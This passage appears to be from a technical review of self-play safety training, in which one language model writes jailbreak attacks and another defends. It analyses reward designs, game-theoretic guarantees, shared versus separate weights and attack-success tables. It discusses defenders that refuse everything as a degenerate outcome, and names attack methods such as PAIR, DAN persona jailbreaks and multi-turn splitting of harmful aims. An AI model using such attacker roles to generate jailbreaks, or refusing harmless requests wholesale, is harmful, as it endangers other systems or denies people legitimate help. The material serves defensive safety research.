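In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Safety Self-Play, which has the same basic design as Self-RedTeam but adds a store of earlier attacks. They describe it as the first use of self-play for language model safety, but Self-RedTeam had appeared seven months earlier.

Safety Self-Play trains on 5,000 harmful goals and no harmless ones. Another language model acts as judge, with the target model's rules on prohibited uses as its guide. It considers how far the answer serves the harmful intent and how severe the violation is, and gives a score from 1 to 5. A refusal or safe redirection scores 1, and an answer that fully carries out the harmful request scores 5. The rewards are

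$$r_{\text{att}} = \frac{\text{Score} - 1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{def}} = \frac{5 - \text{Score}}{4}$$

For example, an answer with a score of 2 gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75. The two rewards add up to 1, so one side's gain is still the other's loss. Unlike WildGuard's yes-or-no labels, the scale gives the attacker partial credit. When every attack in a batch fails, the attacker can still learn from one that drew a slightly unsafe answer. Without harmless prompts, however, the reward doesn't discourage the defender from refusing everything.

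A weight λ sets the importance of the attacker's reward relative to the defender's, and training aims to maximise the average of

$$\lambda\, r_{\text{att}} + r_{\text{def}}$$

Because one set of weights controls both terms of the formula, the game works only if each reward affects just the words written in the corresponding role, as Self-RedTeam's separate advantages ensure. Otherwise, training would maximise the sum of the two terms, which equals $1 - (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{att}}$ because $r_{\text{def}} = 1 - r_{\text{att}}$. At λ = 1, the sum is always 1, so there is nothing to maximise. Below 1, the model could get the highest total by writing attacks that always fail, and above 1 by giving in to every attack. Wang and colleagues list several experimental settings but no value for λ.

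#### How the memory works

The memory has a pool of failures for each role. If the attacker's reward is below 0.5 (a judge score of 1 or 2), its pool stores the harmful goal so that the attacker can try it again later. If the defender's reward is below 0.5 (a score of 4 or 5), its pool stores the attack prompt. Nothing is stored for a score of 3, although Wang and colleagues count it as a successful attack when they test the finished model.

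Once each pool holds more than one batch of eight items, every training step also includes some stored cases. A rule called upper confidence bound (UCB) selects them. It favours items with low rewards and items that the program has rarely replayed:

$$\text{priority}_i = (1 - \bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward for item *i*, $n_i$ is the number of times the program has replayed it, *N* is the number of items in the pool, and *c* is √2. After a replay, the current model's new reward replaces the old one, and the item leaves the pool if the new reward is at least 0.5.

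The number of replays matters far more than the difficulty, at least at first. An item in the pool can have a reward of only 0 or 0.25, so the first term is either 1 or 0.75. The pools in the experiments grew to about 80 items each. At that size, the second term is 2.96 for an item that the program has never replayed, 2.09 after one replay and 1.71 after two, so an easy new case comes before a hard case that has already been replayed. The program roughly takes turns among the cases, choosing harder ones first when they have been replayed equally often.

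As training went on, newer failures replaced most of the early ones in the pools. This helps the defender with attacks it has never refused, but it protects less against forgetting, because a solved attack leaves the pool and returns only if the attacker happens to produce it again. Ma and colleagues' populations kept every earlier attacker, so they did not have this weakness.

#### Whether the memory helps

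Without the pools, the attacker's and defender's rewards mirrored each other and swung around 0.5, with no lasting trend. When Wang and colleagues added the pools, both rewards rose, which they interpret as improvement in both roles. But the two rewards in any single exchange add up to 1, so both averages can rise together only if they cover different exchanges. The replayed cases probably explain the rise, since each role retries problems it had failed. The curves show that the model solves old cases, but not that both roles are becoming stronger against each other.

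A better test is to remove parts of the system and attack the resulting defenders. Wang and colleagues did this with six kinds of attack on four models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged here over the six kinds of attack.

| Model | No replay | Replay, cases chosen at random | Replay, cases chosen by UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
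| Vicuna 7B | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Replay lowered the average ASR for all four models, but self-play alone achieved most of the reduction. The undefended models had an ASR of 75% or more against five of the six attacks in most cases, and self-play without replay brought the rate down to single figures. The benefit of UCB over random choice varies, and for Mistral, random choice did slightly better against three of the six attacks. The paper also reports the complete system's ASR against one attack on Vicuna inconsistently, as 5.1% in the main results and 10.1% in this comparison. The evidence favours keeping a memory of failures, but it is much less clear that the rule for choosing among them matters.

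## What does the game-theoretic safety guarantee prove?

Alongside their experiments, Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof applies to a simplified version of the game and does not establish that training reaches an equilibrium. A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem, just as a useful one does.

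### The theorem and its proof

The simplified game has no seed prompts and no rules about format. An attacker ρ writes a prompt *x*, a defender π answers with *y*, and the judge gives the exchange a score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer always scores −1. A safe answer scores at least 0, with more for a more useful one, and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

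$$\min_{\rho}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Let $(\rho^*,\pi^*)$ be a Nash equilibrium of this game, and let $\pi^*(x)$ be the defender's answer to *x*. Theorem 1 of the paper is then

$$r(x,\pi^*(x)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

The proof considers what each player could gain by switching to a very simple strategy:

1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0 against any attacker. At an equilibrium it cannot gain by switching, so its average score there must already be at least 0.
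2. Suppose that its answer to some prompt $x_0$ scored below 0. Only unsafe answers do, so the score would be −1.
3. The attacker could then send $x_0$ every time and bring the average down to −1.
4. That would be a gain for the attacker, which is impossible at an equilibrium. No such prompt exists.

The conclusion covers even prompts that the attacker never sends, because the attacker could switch to them if they worked.

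### What the proof takes for granted

The argument needs four conditions:

- The players reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues describe the theorem as a statement about equilibria, "not a guarantee of convergence to one".
- The judge is right about safety. If it labels some kind of harmful answer as harmless, the defender can give that answer at equilibrium, and the attacker earns nothing for drawing it out.
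- The attacker can send any prompt. A real attacker is a language model that starts from a given seed and pays a penalty for drifting from its original way of writing, so many prompts are out of its reach.
- A refusal scores 0. The proof would still work if refusals scored more, but not if they scored less, because refusing everything would no longer guarantee the defender an average of at least 0.

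Liu and colleagues point out that the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during the game, which they take as evidence that training moves towards the safe equilibrium. But the defender would also reach that rate against a weak attacker, whereas at equilibrium it would withstand even the best possible one. PAIR, an automated attack that keeps revising a single prompt based on the target's answers, succeeded against their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 30.5% of the time before training and 18.5% after. A different classifier judged this test, which may account for some of the remaining successes. Training helped, but it did not produce the defender that the theorem describes.

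The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Language models sample their answers, so for them the argument only limits the average score on each prompt. For example, an equilibrium could have an average score of 0 and include a prompt that the attacker never sends, with a useful answer worth +1 and a harmful one worth −1. If the defender would give each answer half the time, it would also average 0 on this prompt, and the attacker would gain nothing by switching to it. The equilibrium still holds, even though half of the defender's answers to that prompt would be harmful.

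*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best available answer to every prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. If a safe fallback such as refusal is always available, the best answer never scores below 0, so the defender never gives a harmful answer, even by chance. This conclusion is stronger almost entirely because the definition is stricter. Wen and colleagues consider computing such an equilibrium exactly to be generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by training one player while the other stays fixed. The defender is trained only on prompts that the current attacker writes, so the training cannot directly enforce good answers to other prompts.

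### A defender that refuses everything

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, object that the equilibria of this game include useless defenders. A game with only two prompts is enough to see why. One prompt is harmful and scores −1 if the defender answers it. The other is harmless and scores +1 if the defender answers it. Refusing either one scores 0. The table gives the defender's score:

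| Defender | Attacker sends the harmful prompt | Attacker sends the harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses only the harmful prompt | 0 | +1 |
| Answers everything | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the attacker always sends the harmful prompt. A defender that refuses everything and one that refuses only the harmful prompt both score 0. Neither can do better against this attacker, and the attacker cannot push either of them below 0, so the attacker is in equilibrium with each. The same is true of any defender in between, such as one that would answer the harmless prompt 30% of the time. All these defenders earn the same reward in training because the attacker never sends the harmless prompt.

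La Malfa and colleagues call the best of these defenders an oracle. It gives a safe response to every malicious prompt and the most helpful safe response to every other prompt. Theorem 1 holds for both the oracle and the defender that refuses everything.

The useless equilibrium exists only if the attacker sends nothing that the defender could gain by answering. If 5% of the prompts in the example were harmless, answering them would raise the defender's average from 0 to 0.05, and refusing everything would no longer be an equilibrium. The gain is small, however, and La Malfa and colleagues prove a general limit on it. If $V(\rho,\pi)$ is the average score, then for any defender π and any two attackers ρ and ρ′,

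$$\left|V(\rho,\pi)-V(\rho',\pi)\right| \le 2\,D_{\text{TV}}(\rho,\rho')$$

The total variation distance, $D_{\text{TV}}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two attackers assign to the same set of prompts. In the example it is 0.05, so the defender could gain at most 0.1. An attacker that sends few harmless prompts gives the defender only a weak incentive to stop refusing them.

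In *Reflections and Fragments*, which shares two authors with the Self-RedTeam paper, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) extend the objection to conversations of several turns. They prove that refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy if the game scores only malicious conversations and refusals never cause harm themselves. As a remedy, they propose that the designer consider only defenders that never fail in a malicious conversation, and look among them for the one that is most helpful in its worst harmless conversation. In the two-prompt game, the defender that refuses everything and the one that refuses only the harmful prompt both meet the safety requirement, but the designer would choose the second because only it answers the harmless prompt.

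### The reward used in training

The objection applies more to the theorem's game than to the training, where half the seeds are harmless and the attacker gains from needless refusals. If the defender refused everything, the attacker would send harmless prompts, because refusing those earns the defender 0 instead of +2 in the earlier reward tables. The defender would then gain by answering them, so these two strategies are not an equilibrium.

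Similar reasoning gives a stronger result than Theorem 1 for these two rewards. Suppose a defender could classify every prompt as the judge does. It would earn the maximum reward of +2 every time by refusing harmful prompts and safely answering harmless ones. Its average at equilibrium must then also be +2, and if any prompt earned it less, the attacker would switch to that prompt. At equilibrium, the defender therefore refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one. This result needs a much stronger assumption than Theorem 1, because any model can refuse everything but perhaps none can classify every disguised prompt correctly.

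This reward also differs from the one in Theorem 1. A refusal earns +2 or 0, depending on the prompt, and a score of at least 0 no longer means the answer is safe. If the defender gives a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels harmless, it loses one point for the harm and gains one for not refusing, for a total of 0. The full reward is also not zero-sum, because it includes terms for format and for keeping the seed's class.

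In an appendix on the theorem's scope, Liu and colleagues suggest treating the extra terms as rules of the game rather than payoffs. Both players must follow the format, the attacker must remain able to produce harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. The rest of the reward is zero-sum, and they conclude that the guarantee applies unchanged. But the proof relies on strategies that these rules exclude. A defender that refuses everything also refuses harmless requests, and an attacker that sends the same harmful prompt every time apparently breaks the rule about harmless ones.

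The proof can be repaired by choosing other strategies. The defender classifies every prompt correctly, which the rules allow. The attacker changes the rewrite of a single seed and leaves the others alone, so the mix of harmful and harmless prompts stays the same. If the new rewrite earned the defender less than +2, the defender's average reward would fall, and the original pair could not have been an equilibrium. The repaired guarantee covers only the prompts that the rules allow the attacker to write from the training seeds, and an outsider who attacks the finished model does not have to follow those rules.

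Training doesn't strictly enforce the attacker's rules either; it only penalises violations. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalised game approaches the one with strict rules as the penalty grows, and that a large enough penalty gives a good approximation. In practice, the penalty is fixed, and an attacker whose attacks succeed often enough can still gain more reward than it loses by changing a seed's class.

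### Why training may never settle

Even if a game has a suitable equilibrium, gradient updates may not reach it. This problem is separate from any conflict between the two roles' updates when they share weights. Suppose the attacker can disguise a harmful request as a story or as a technical question. Let *a* measure how much the attacker prefers stories, with negative values meaning it prefers technical questions. Let *d* measure how much more suspicious the defender is of stories, with negative values meaning it is more suspicious of technical questions. The defender does well when its suspicion matches the attacks, so let its reward be *ad* and the attacker's −*ad*. The equilibrium is *a* = *d* = 0, where the attacker has no preference between the disguises and the defender is equally suspicious of both.

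If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the new values are

$$d' = d + \eta a, \qquad a' = a - \eta d$$

and the squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

$$a'^2 + d'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(a^2+d^2).$$

When the attacker uses stories more often, the defender becomes more likely to refuse them. The attacker then shifts to technical questions, the defender follows, and the attacker returns to stories. Each step takes them further from the equilibrium. With a step size of η = 0.1, the distance grows by 64% in 100 steps. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) explains this geometrically. With infinitely small steps, the players would move in a circle around the equilibrium, but a step of finite size follows the tangent and ends outside the circle.

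For many learning methods, the strategies approach an equilibrium only when averaged over time. According to *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020), the latest strategies commonly diverge or cycle. To use the average, a developer would have to keep every version of the defender and pick one at random for each conversation, but developers usually deploy a single late version. Ma and colleagues trained populations of attackers and defenders, which come closer to such an average.

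Some modified gradient methods do converge in zero-sum games. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) gives the extra-gradient and optimistic gradient methods as examples. Both adjust each step using an estimate of where the game is heading, which Self-RedTeam's training algorithm, REINFORCE++, does not do. Adding such an adjustment would not be enough to guarantee convergence. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) notes that the known guarantees covered only restricted classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum ones, and Self-RedTeam's full reward is not zero-sum. The reward in the example is also a simple product of two numbers, while a language model's reward depends in a far more complicated way on billions of weights.

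A penalty for drifting from the starting model can reduce the cycling. In the example, a strong enough pull towards fixed reference values makes *a* and *d* settle, but generally not at the original equilibrium of 0. La Malfa and colleagues leave convergence guarantees for multi-turn self-play to future work in *Reflections and Fragments*. In experiments, the clearest hint of cycling is that rewards swing when Safety Self-Play runs without its memory of failures, but two players improving at the same pace could also produce these swings.

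## Should attacker and defender share the same weights?

Training can cycle whether or not the two roles share weights, but sharing adds another difficulty because every update for one role also changes the other. Liu and colleagues share weights anyway, while Paulus and colleagues avoid the problem by using two models. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues freeze one shared model and train a small add-on for each role.

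### The case for sharing

The clearest advantage of sharing weights is that it saves memory, as described earlier. A second trainable model would roughly double the space needed for weights, gradients and the optimiser's running averages.

Sharing weights may also make training more stable. La Malfa and colleagues argue against sharing but accept that it improves stability and performance. A plausible reason is that neither role can fall far behind the other in general ability. If the roles use separate models and one wins almost every exchange, the rewards hardly vary and neither model learns much.

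The third argument is that each role may learn from the other. A model that has practised disguising harmful requests might recognise a disguise more easily. There is only indirect evidence for this. In *Reflections and Fragments* (October 2026), La Malfa and colleagues ignored the rewards and calculated how the weights would change if training made each role's own text more probable. The two changes pointed slightly in the same direction. But both roles write fluent English about the same topic, which could explain the overlap without any transfer of skill from attack to defence.

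### Attackers that refuse and defenders that can attack

The defender learns to refuse harmful requests, and half of the attacker's tasks begin with one. If the two roles share weights, the attacker may also learn to refuse and stop writing attacks. Paulus and colleagues name this risk, but their evidence comes from a model that had not yet been trained through self-play. Llama 3.1 with its usual safety training refused to write attacks, so they used a version with its refusals removed as the attacker and the ordinary version as the defender.

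An attacker and defender that share weights start with the same tendency to refuse. Liu and colleagues first tried a modified Llama, and the defender had to learn refusal almost from nothing. Their results with later models that had ordinary safety training suggest that an attacker's initial reluctance does not always prevent self-play.

Self-RedTeam's reward also discourages the attacker from refusing. Suppose the attacker answers a harmful seed with an apology, and the defender receives the apology as its prompt. The judge would presumably label it harmless, so the attacker would be penalised for changing the seed's class. If the defender then replied helpfully, both of the attacker's outcome rewards would also be negative. If each reward is either 1 or −1, the attacker's total would be −3, compared with −1 for a faithful attack that the defender refuses. This only works if the model sometimes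 writes a real attack. If it refuses every time, all its outputs earn similar rewards, and the update has no better behaviour to reinforce.

Self-RedTeam's defenders became better at refusing harmful requests even though they shared weights with the attackers. Paulus and colleagues used separate models because they doubted that a good attacker could also be a safe defender. That doubt is too strong if it means that the model cannot refuse such requests. But it is a real concern for release, because anyone who gives the finished model the attacker's instruction may get attacks to use against other systems. A developer who trains the roles separately can release the defender and keep the attacker private.

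### The gradient argument

The main theoretical objection concerns the updates themselves. La Malfa and colleagues consider a zero-sum game in which one policy $\pi_\theta$ writes the prompt *x* and the answer *y*. The defender's reward is *r* and the attacker's is −*r*. If each role learns only from its own words, the combined update to the shared weights θ follows

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\right)\right]$$

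The first term inside the brackets changes the defender's answers, and the second changes the attacker's prompts. As described earlier, the sign of *r* makes failed attacks and harmful answers less probable and successful attacks and safe answers more probable. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes interfere with each other because they affect the same weights. In their view, the model learns to avoid prompts it already resists instead of finding stronger attacks, and ends in a "stagnant middle ground". They call this self-consistency.

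But two separate models would make the same changes. The signs in the formula therefore do not show that sharing causes any harm.

A further step in the argument has a similar weakness. If $J_D$ and $J_A$ are the two roles' average rewards, a defender update of size η changes the attacker's average to approximately

$$J_A(\theta)+\eta\,\nabla J_A(\theta)\cdot\nabla J_D(\theta)$$

La Malfa and colleagues interpret the last term as measuring how strongly shared weights tie the roles together. But with the averages as they define them, $J_A=-J_D$ in a zero-sum game, so the term is always $-\eta\,\lVert\nabla J_D\rVert^2$. This means that the attacker earns less when the defender improves, which is also true of two separate models.

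The formula also treats both roles as one distribution. La Malfa and colleagues leave out the instructions and state that this loses no generality, but in Self-RedTeam each role has its own instruction. The attacker's update changes the probability of a prompt given the attacker's instruction and a seed, while the defender's update changes the probability of an answer given the defender's instruction and a prompt. If the model were a lookup table with a separate entry for each instruction and input, the two updates would change different entries and could not interfere. A neural network reuses many weights for both roles, so some interference is likely, but how much depends on the network and has to be measured.

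A better measure starts from the change that each role's own rewards call for. Let $g_A$ be the attacker's gradient, calculated from its own words, and $g_D$ the defender's. A shared update moves the weights by $\eta(g_A+g_D)$. For a small step, the gain that each role makes through its own behaviour is approximately

$$\text{attacker: } \eta\left(\lVert g_A\rVert^2+g_A\cdot g_D\right), \qquad \text{defender: } \eta\left(\lVert g_D\rVert^2+g_A\cdot g_D\right)$$

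Sharing weights adds $g_A\cdot g_D$, the dot product of the attacker's and defender's gradients, to each role's progress. If it is negative, both roles progress less than they would with separate weights. When the gradients are equally long, each role makes 1 + *c* times the progress it would make with separate weights, where *c* is the cosine similarity of the gradients. The value of *c* is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite gradients, in which case the two updates cancel completely.

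### How large is the conflict?

La Malfa and colleagues measured this cosine in *Reflections and Fragments*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model played both attacker and defender in conversations that each began with one of 250 harmful goals or 250 harmless requests. For each conversation, they calculated each role's gradient and compared the two. The table gives the mean cosines, and its last column shows the progress each role would lose if both gradients were equally long.

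| Gradients compared | Prompts | Mean cosine | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model in both roles, shared weights | All | −0.0083 | 0.8% |
| Original model in both roles, shared weights | Harmful | −0.0100 | 1.0% |
| The same, with one reward for the whole conversation | Harmful | −0.0569 | 5.7% |
| Separately trained roles, gradients for the shared base weights | All | −0.0062 | 0.6% |
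| Separately trained roles, gradients for their own add-on weights | All | −0.0001 | None |

The two updates conflict, but only very slightly. Their mean cosine of −0.0083 corresponds to an angle of 90.5 degrees, which is almost a right angle. Unrelated gradients also have small cosines by chance, typically about 0.0032 in either direction for these weights, and the measured mean is between two and three times that size. The conflict is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the mean covers 500 conversations and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0100 to −0.0066.

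The separate add-ons have a mean cosine of −0.0001, which is indistinguishable from zero. They would avoid interference whatever the cosine, because each role updates different weights and neither update can directly change the other role's add-on.

The low figure for shared weights describes only the start of training, because the shared model had not been through self-play. The result after training, −0.0062, does not suggest that the conflict grows later, but it comes from roles that were trained separately. A role can also lose more progress if the other role's gradient is much longer than its own. With a cosine of −0.0083 and a defender gradient ten times as long as the attacker's, the attacker would lose about 8% of its progress.

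The design of the reward matters more than any of these. In the main measurement, a judge scored harmful progress after every turn. When La Malfa and colleagues used only the final verdict, the conflict on harmful prompts was almost six times as large, at −0.0569. That figure may be a better guide to Self-RedTeam, which also gives one set of rewards for a whole exchange. Even with that much conflict, each role would keep about 94% of its progress if the two gradients were equally long.

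An actual update also combines many conversations, so the attacker's gradient from one conversation meets the defender's gradient from another. For such mismatched pairs on harmful prompts, La Malfa and colleagues found a mean cosine of +0.00095. A batch of *n* conversations has *n* matching pairs and *n*(*n* − 1) mismatched ones. If all gradients have the same length, the combined product of the two roles' gradients is proportional to

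$$-0.00998\,n+0.00095\,n(n-1)$$

This is negative for small batches but positive for batches of 12 or more conversations. The mismatched average is so small that it might differ on other prompts. Still, these numbers do not support the idea that the two roles block each other's learning.

### Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play: one adapter per role

The remedy that La Malfa and colleagues propose in *The Attacker in the Mirror* is Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS). It keeps a single base model frozen and trains one LoRA adapter for the attacker and another for the defender. An adapter changes a weight matrix *W* of the base model to

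$$W+\frac{\alpha}{k}\,BA$$

Here *A* and *B* are narrow matrices, the rank *k* sets how narrow they are, and α scales the change. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. La Malfa and colleagues used ranks of 16 and 32 and set α equal to the rank.

An exchange works as in Self-RedTeam, with the same instructions and the same judge, WildGuard. The model writes the prompt using the attacker's adapter and answers it using the defender's. Each role's reward then updates only that role's adapter.

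Adapters greatly weaken the argument for sharing weights to save memory. In the later experiments with the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, each copy of the base model took 72 GB, while the adapters and their optimiser added about 0.5 GB in total. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a full training run took five hours on three H200 GPUs.

Giving the attacker and defender separate weights has a limited theoretical benefit. La Malfa and colleagues prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that, under a standard smoothness condition, a small enough update to the defender raises its average reward against the current attacker. The attacker still affects what the defender learns, because it writes the defender's prompts. The proof does not imply that training reaches an equilibrium or produces a safe model.

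#### Stronger attackers

To compare attackers, La Malfa and colleagues gave each one 100 harmful requests to rewrite and used GPT-5.4 to judge the answers. They first attacked the original Qwen2.5 models and then set each method's attacker against the other method's defender.

| Attacker | Target | ASR, 3B | ASR, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
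| ABS | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS defender | 6% | 6% |

The ABS attackers were clearly stronger. Gaps of 17 and 15 points against the same original models are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 requests.

La Malfa and colleagues conclude from the cross-play results that the shared-weight defender is "markedly more permissive". But these pairings change both the attacker and the defender, so they need to be compared with the results for the original model. The Self-RedTeam defender reduced the ABS attacker's success rate by 51% at 3B and 25% at 7B. The ABS defender reduced the Self-RedTeam attacker's rate by 67% and 33%. With 100 requests per pairing, those reductions are too similar to show that either defender is better. Most of the difference in the cross-play results seems to come from the attackers.

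At 3B, Self-RedTeam was weak partly because its attacker failed to do the task. La Malfa and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to analyse the outputs, and found that this attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of a prompt. Conflict between the roles could have caused this, but full fine-tuning may simply have damaged a small model. The 3B Self-RedTeam model averaged 67.1% accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 74.5% for the original model and 73.8% for ABS. At 14B, all three were within half a point of each other.

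#### Mixed gains in safety

The stronger ABS attackers produced safer defenders than Self-RedTeam at only one of three model sizes. This is some evidence that weak attackers were not limiting Self-RedTeam. The table shows ASR on four sets of ready-made attacks, including DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona.

| Qwen2.5 model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
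|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 28.2% | 94.9% | 67.7% | 24.1% |
| 3B, Self-RedTeam | 23.4% | 88.5% | 60.3% | 15.6% |
| 3B, ABS | 12.2% | 72.1% | 32.0% | 8.8% |
| 7B, original | 27.9% | 89.7% | 61.3% | 23.4% |
| 7B, Self-RedTeam | 17.8% | 72.6% | 42.3% | 15.6% |
| 7B, ABS | 16.9% | 75.6% | 38.3% | 15.6% |
| 14B, original | 14.6% | 84.5% | 64.7% | 11.9% |
| 14B, Self-RedTeam | 11.6% | 66.1% | 46.7% | 5.6% |
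| 14B, ABS | 13.1% | 70.6% | 44.6% | 9.3% |

At 3B, ABS was better on every test, often by a wide margin. At 7B, the two methods were about equal, although the ABS attacker had been more than twice as successful against the original model. At 14B, Self-RedTeam did better on three of the four tests. The 14B ABS model also complied with 2.2% of the plain harmful requests in WildGuardTest, slightly more than the original model's 1.7%. However, ABS refused more StrongREJECT prompts than Self-RedTeam at all three sizes, and the gap was largest at 7B (64.4% against 37.1%).

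Some ABS runs collapsed, typically producing endless exclamation marks. The 7B model with rank-32 adapters seemed fine after 50 steps, with an ASR of 21.7% on WildGuardTest. After 100 steps, its ASR was 80.7% on WildGuardTest and 100% on WildJailbreak, and it complied with only 3.2% of the harmless XSTest requests. If the output was nonsense, the high ASR probably reflects how the tests score broken answers rather than an increase in harmful compliance. The 7B model in the table above uses rank 16 and did not collapse. La Malfa and colleagues warn that larger models need careful tuning to avoid such failures.

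These experiments cannot show how much of the difference comes from separating the roles, because ABS also trains small adapters on a frozen model, while Self-RedTeam updates every weight. A direct test would compare one adapter trained for both roles with two separate adapters under the same settings, but *The Attacker in the Mirror* does not include this comparison. Freezing the base model could account for the better reasoning scores at 3B, and perhaps for some of the attackers' advantage.

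#### Adapters in longer conversations

In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues extended ABS to attacks that divide a harmful aim among several harmless-looking turns. They tested every combination of original and trained roles on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 1,040 harmful goals:

| | Original defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 18.6% | 8.2% |
| Trained attacker | 23.5% | 10.9% |

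Training improved the attacker against both defenders and the defender against both attackers, with a much larger gain for the defender. However, 475 of the goals had also appeared in the training data. The experiments show that separate adapters can work, but they did not include a shared-weight system, so they do not show that sharing would have done worse.

### AdvGame: two models and a judge that compares

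Paulus and colleagues go further and give each role a complete model of its own. Their system, AdvGame, also changes the reward and the way it generates training data. One step of its main version runs as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed prompt.
2. The defender writes two answers to each version.
3. For each version, a judge chooses the better answer. With a harmless seed, this is the more helpful one. With a harmful seed, it is the better deflection, a reply that offers safe, related information.
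4. The judge then compares the two versions, using the defender's better answer to each. With a harmful seed, the version that drew more compliance wins. With a harmless seed, the version that drew more deflection wins.
5. Each model trains on its winners and losers by DPO, the preference method that SEAS also uses.

These comparisons implement the attacker's reward described earlier, which gives nothing for causing nonsense. If a rewrite changes the meaning of its seed, the judge can't soundly compare the answers, so the defender's winning answer is chosen at random.

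Paulus and colleagues use comparisons because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving each an accurate score. A comparison also provides some information when both answers are refusals, since one may be more useful than the other.

After every update, the program adds the new attacker and defender weights to a running average for each model, then uses the averaged models to generate the next prompts and answers. This smooths out sudden changes in either model. This works with DPO because DPO can train a model on text generated by a slightly different one.

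AdvGame's defender was much safer than Self-RedTeam's, but Paulus and colleagues' variations suggest that separate weights explain only part of the gap. The table gives the ASR for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, as judged by GPT-4o, so its figures are not comparable with those for ABS.

| System | Weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
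| Self-RedTeam | Shared | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with reinforcement learning on scores | Separate | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame with DPO, no averaged models | Separate | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame with DPO, answers scored one at a time | Separate | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, main version | Separate | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The version of AdvGame trained by reinforcement learning on scores is the closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate models and its reward, which is not zero-sum. It beat Self-RedTeam by only 2 points on HarmBench and 5 on DAN, but by 19 on WildJailbreak. Without the averaged models, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests, despite having separate weights. Most of the full system's advantage thus depends on how it judges answers and generates data. No published comparison of these systems combines those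 features with shared weights, so the benefit of separate weights alone remains uncertain.

AdvGame also takes a lot of compute. Paulus and colleagues used 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours to train models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with half the GPUs generating text and half updating the weights.

### Taking turns and training the judge

MAGIC, which trains one player at a time, also uses separate models and updates all their weights. La Malfa and colleagues describe this separation as a way to reduce conflict between the attacker's and defender's objectives.

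AdvGRPO and CHASE also alternate between training the attacker and the defender. AdvGRPO switches every 10 steps and keeps the two roles' rewards in separate channels. Its curriculum starts with single prompts and moves on to attacks over several turns. CHASE uses black-box updates, in which each side learns from the other's text without access to its weights or gradients. In principle, the opponent could therefore be a model available to the developer only through an online service.

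Alternation does not remove the conflict within shared weights, because a defender update still changes the attacker even if the attacker's turn comes later. It does help with the cycling described earlier. In the example with two disguises, *a* measures the attacker's preference for stories and *d* the defender's suspicion of them. If the defender moves first and the attacker responds to its new position, the updates are

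$$d'=d+\eta a, \qquad a'=a-\eta d'$$

Each pair of updates then leaves $a^2+d^2+\eta ad$ unchanged. For step sizes below 2, this keeps the players on a closed curve around the equilibrium without reaching it, whereas simultaneous updates drive them steadily outwards. In this simple game, ten steps against a fixed opponent equal one step ten times as long, so switching every ten steps has the same effect if η is below 0.2.

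TriPlay-RL, by Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), adds an evaluator that judges the exchanges and trains along with the attacker and defender. La Malfa and colleagues describe this as a way to stabilise joint development. A fixed judge makes the same errors throughout training, and both players can learn to exploit them. A trained evaluator may correct some of those errors, but the standard for success then changes during training. A rising reward could therefore mean either a better defender or a more lenient evaluator, and an independent test is needed to distinguish the two.

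| Method | Arrangement of the roles | Distinctive features |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One set of weights, with a different instruction for each role | Rewards averaged separately for each role; both roles updated together |
| Safety Self-Play | One set of weights, with a different instruction for each role | Graded score; memory of past failures |
| ABS | One frozen model, with a LoRA adapter for each role | Same instructions and judge as Self-RedTeam; little extra memory |
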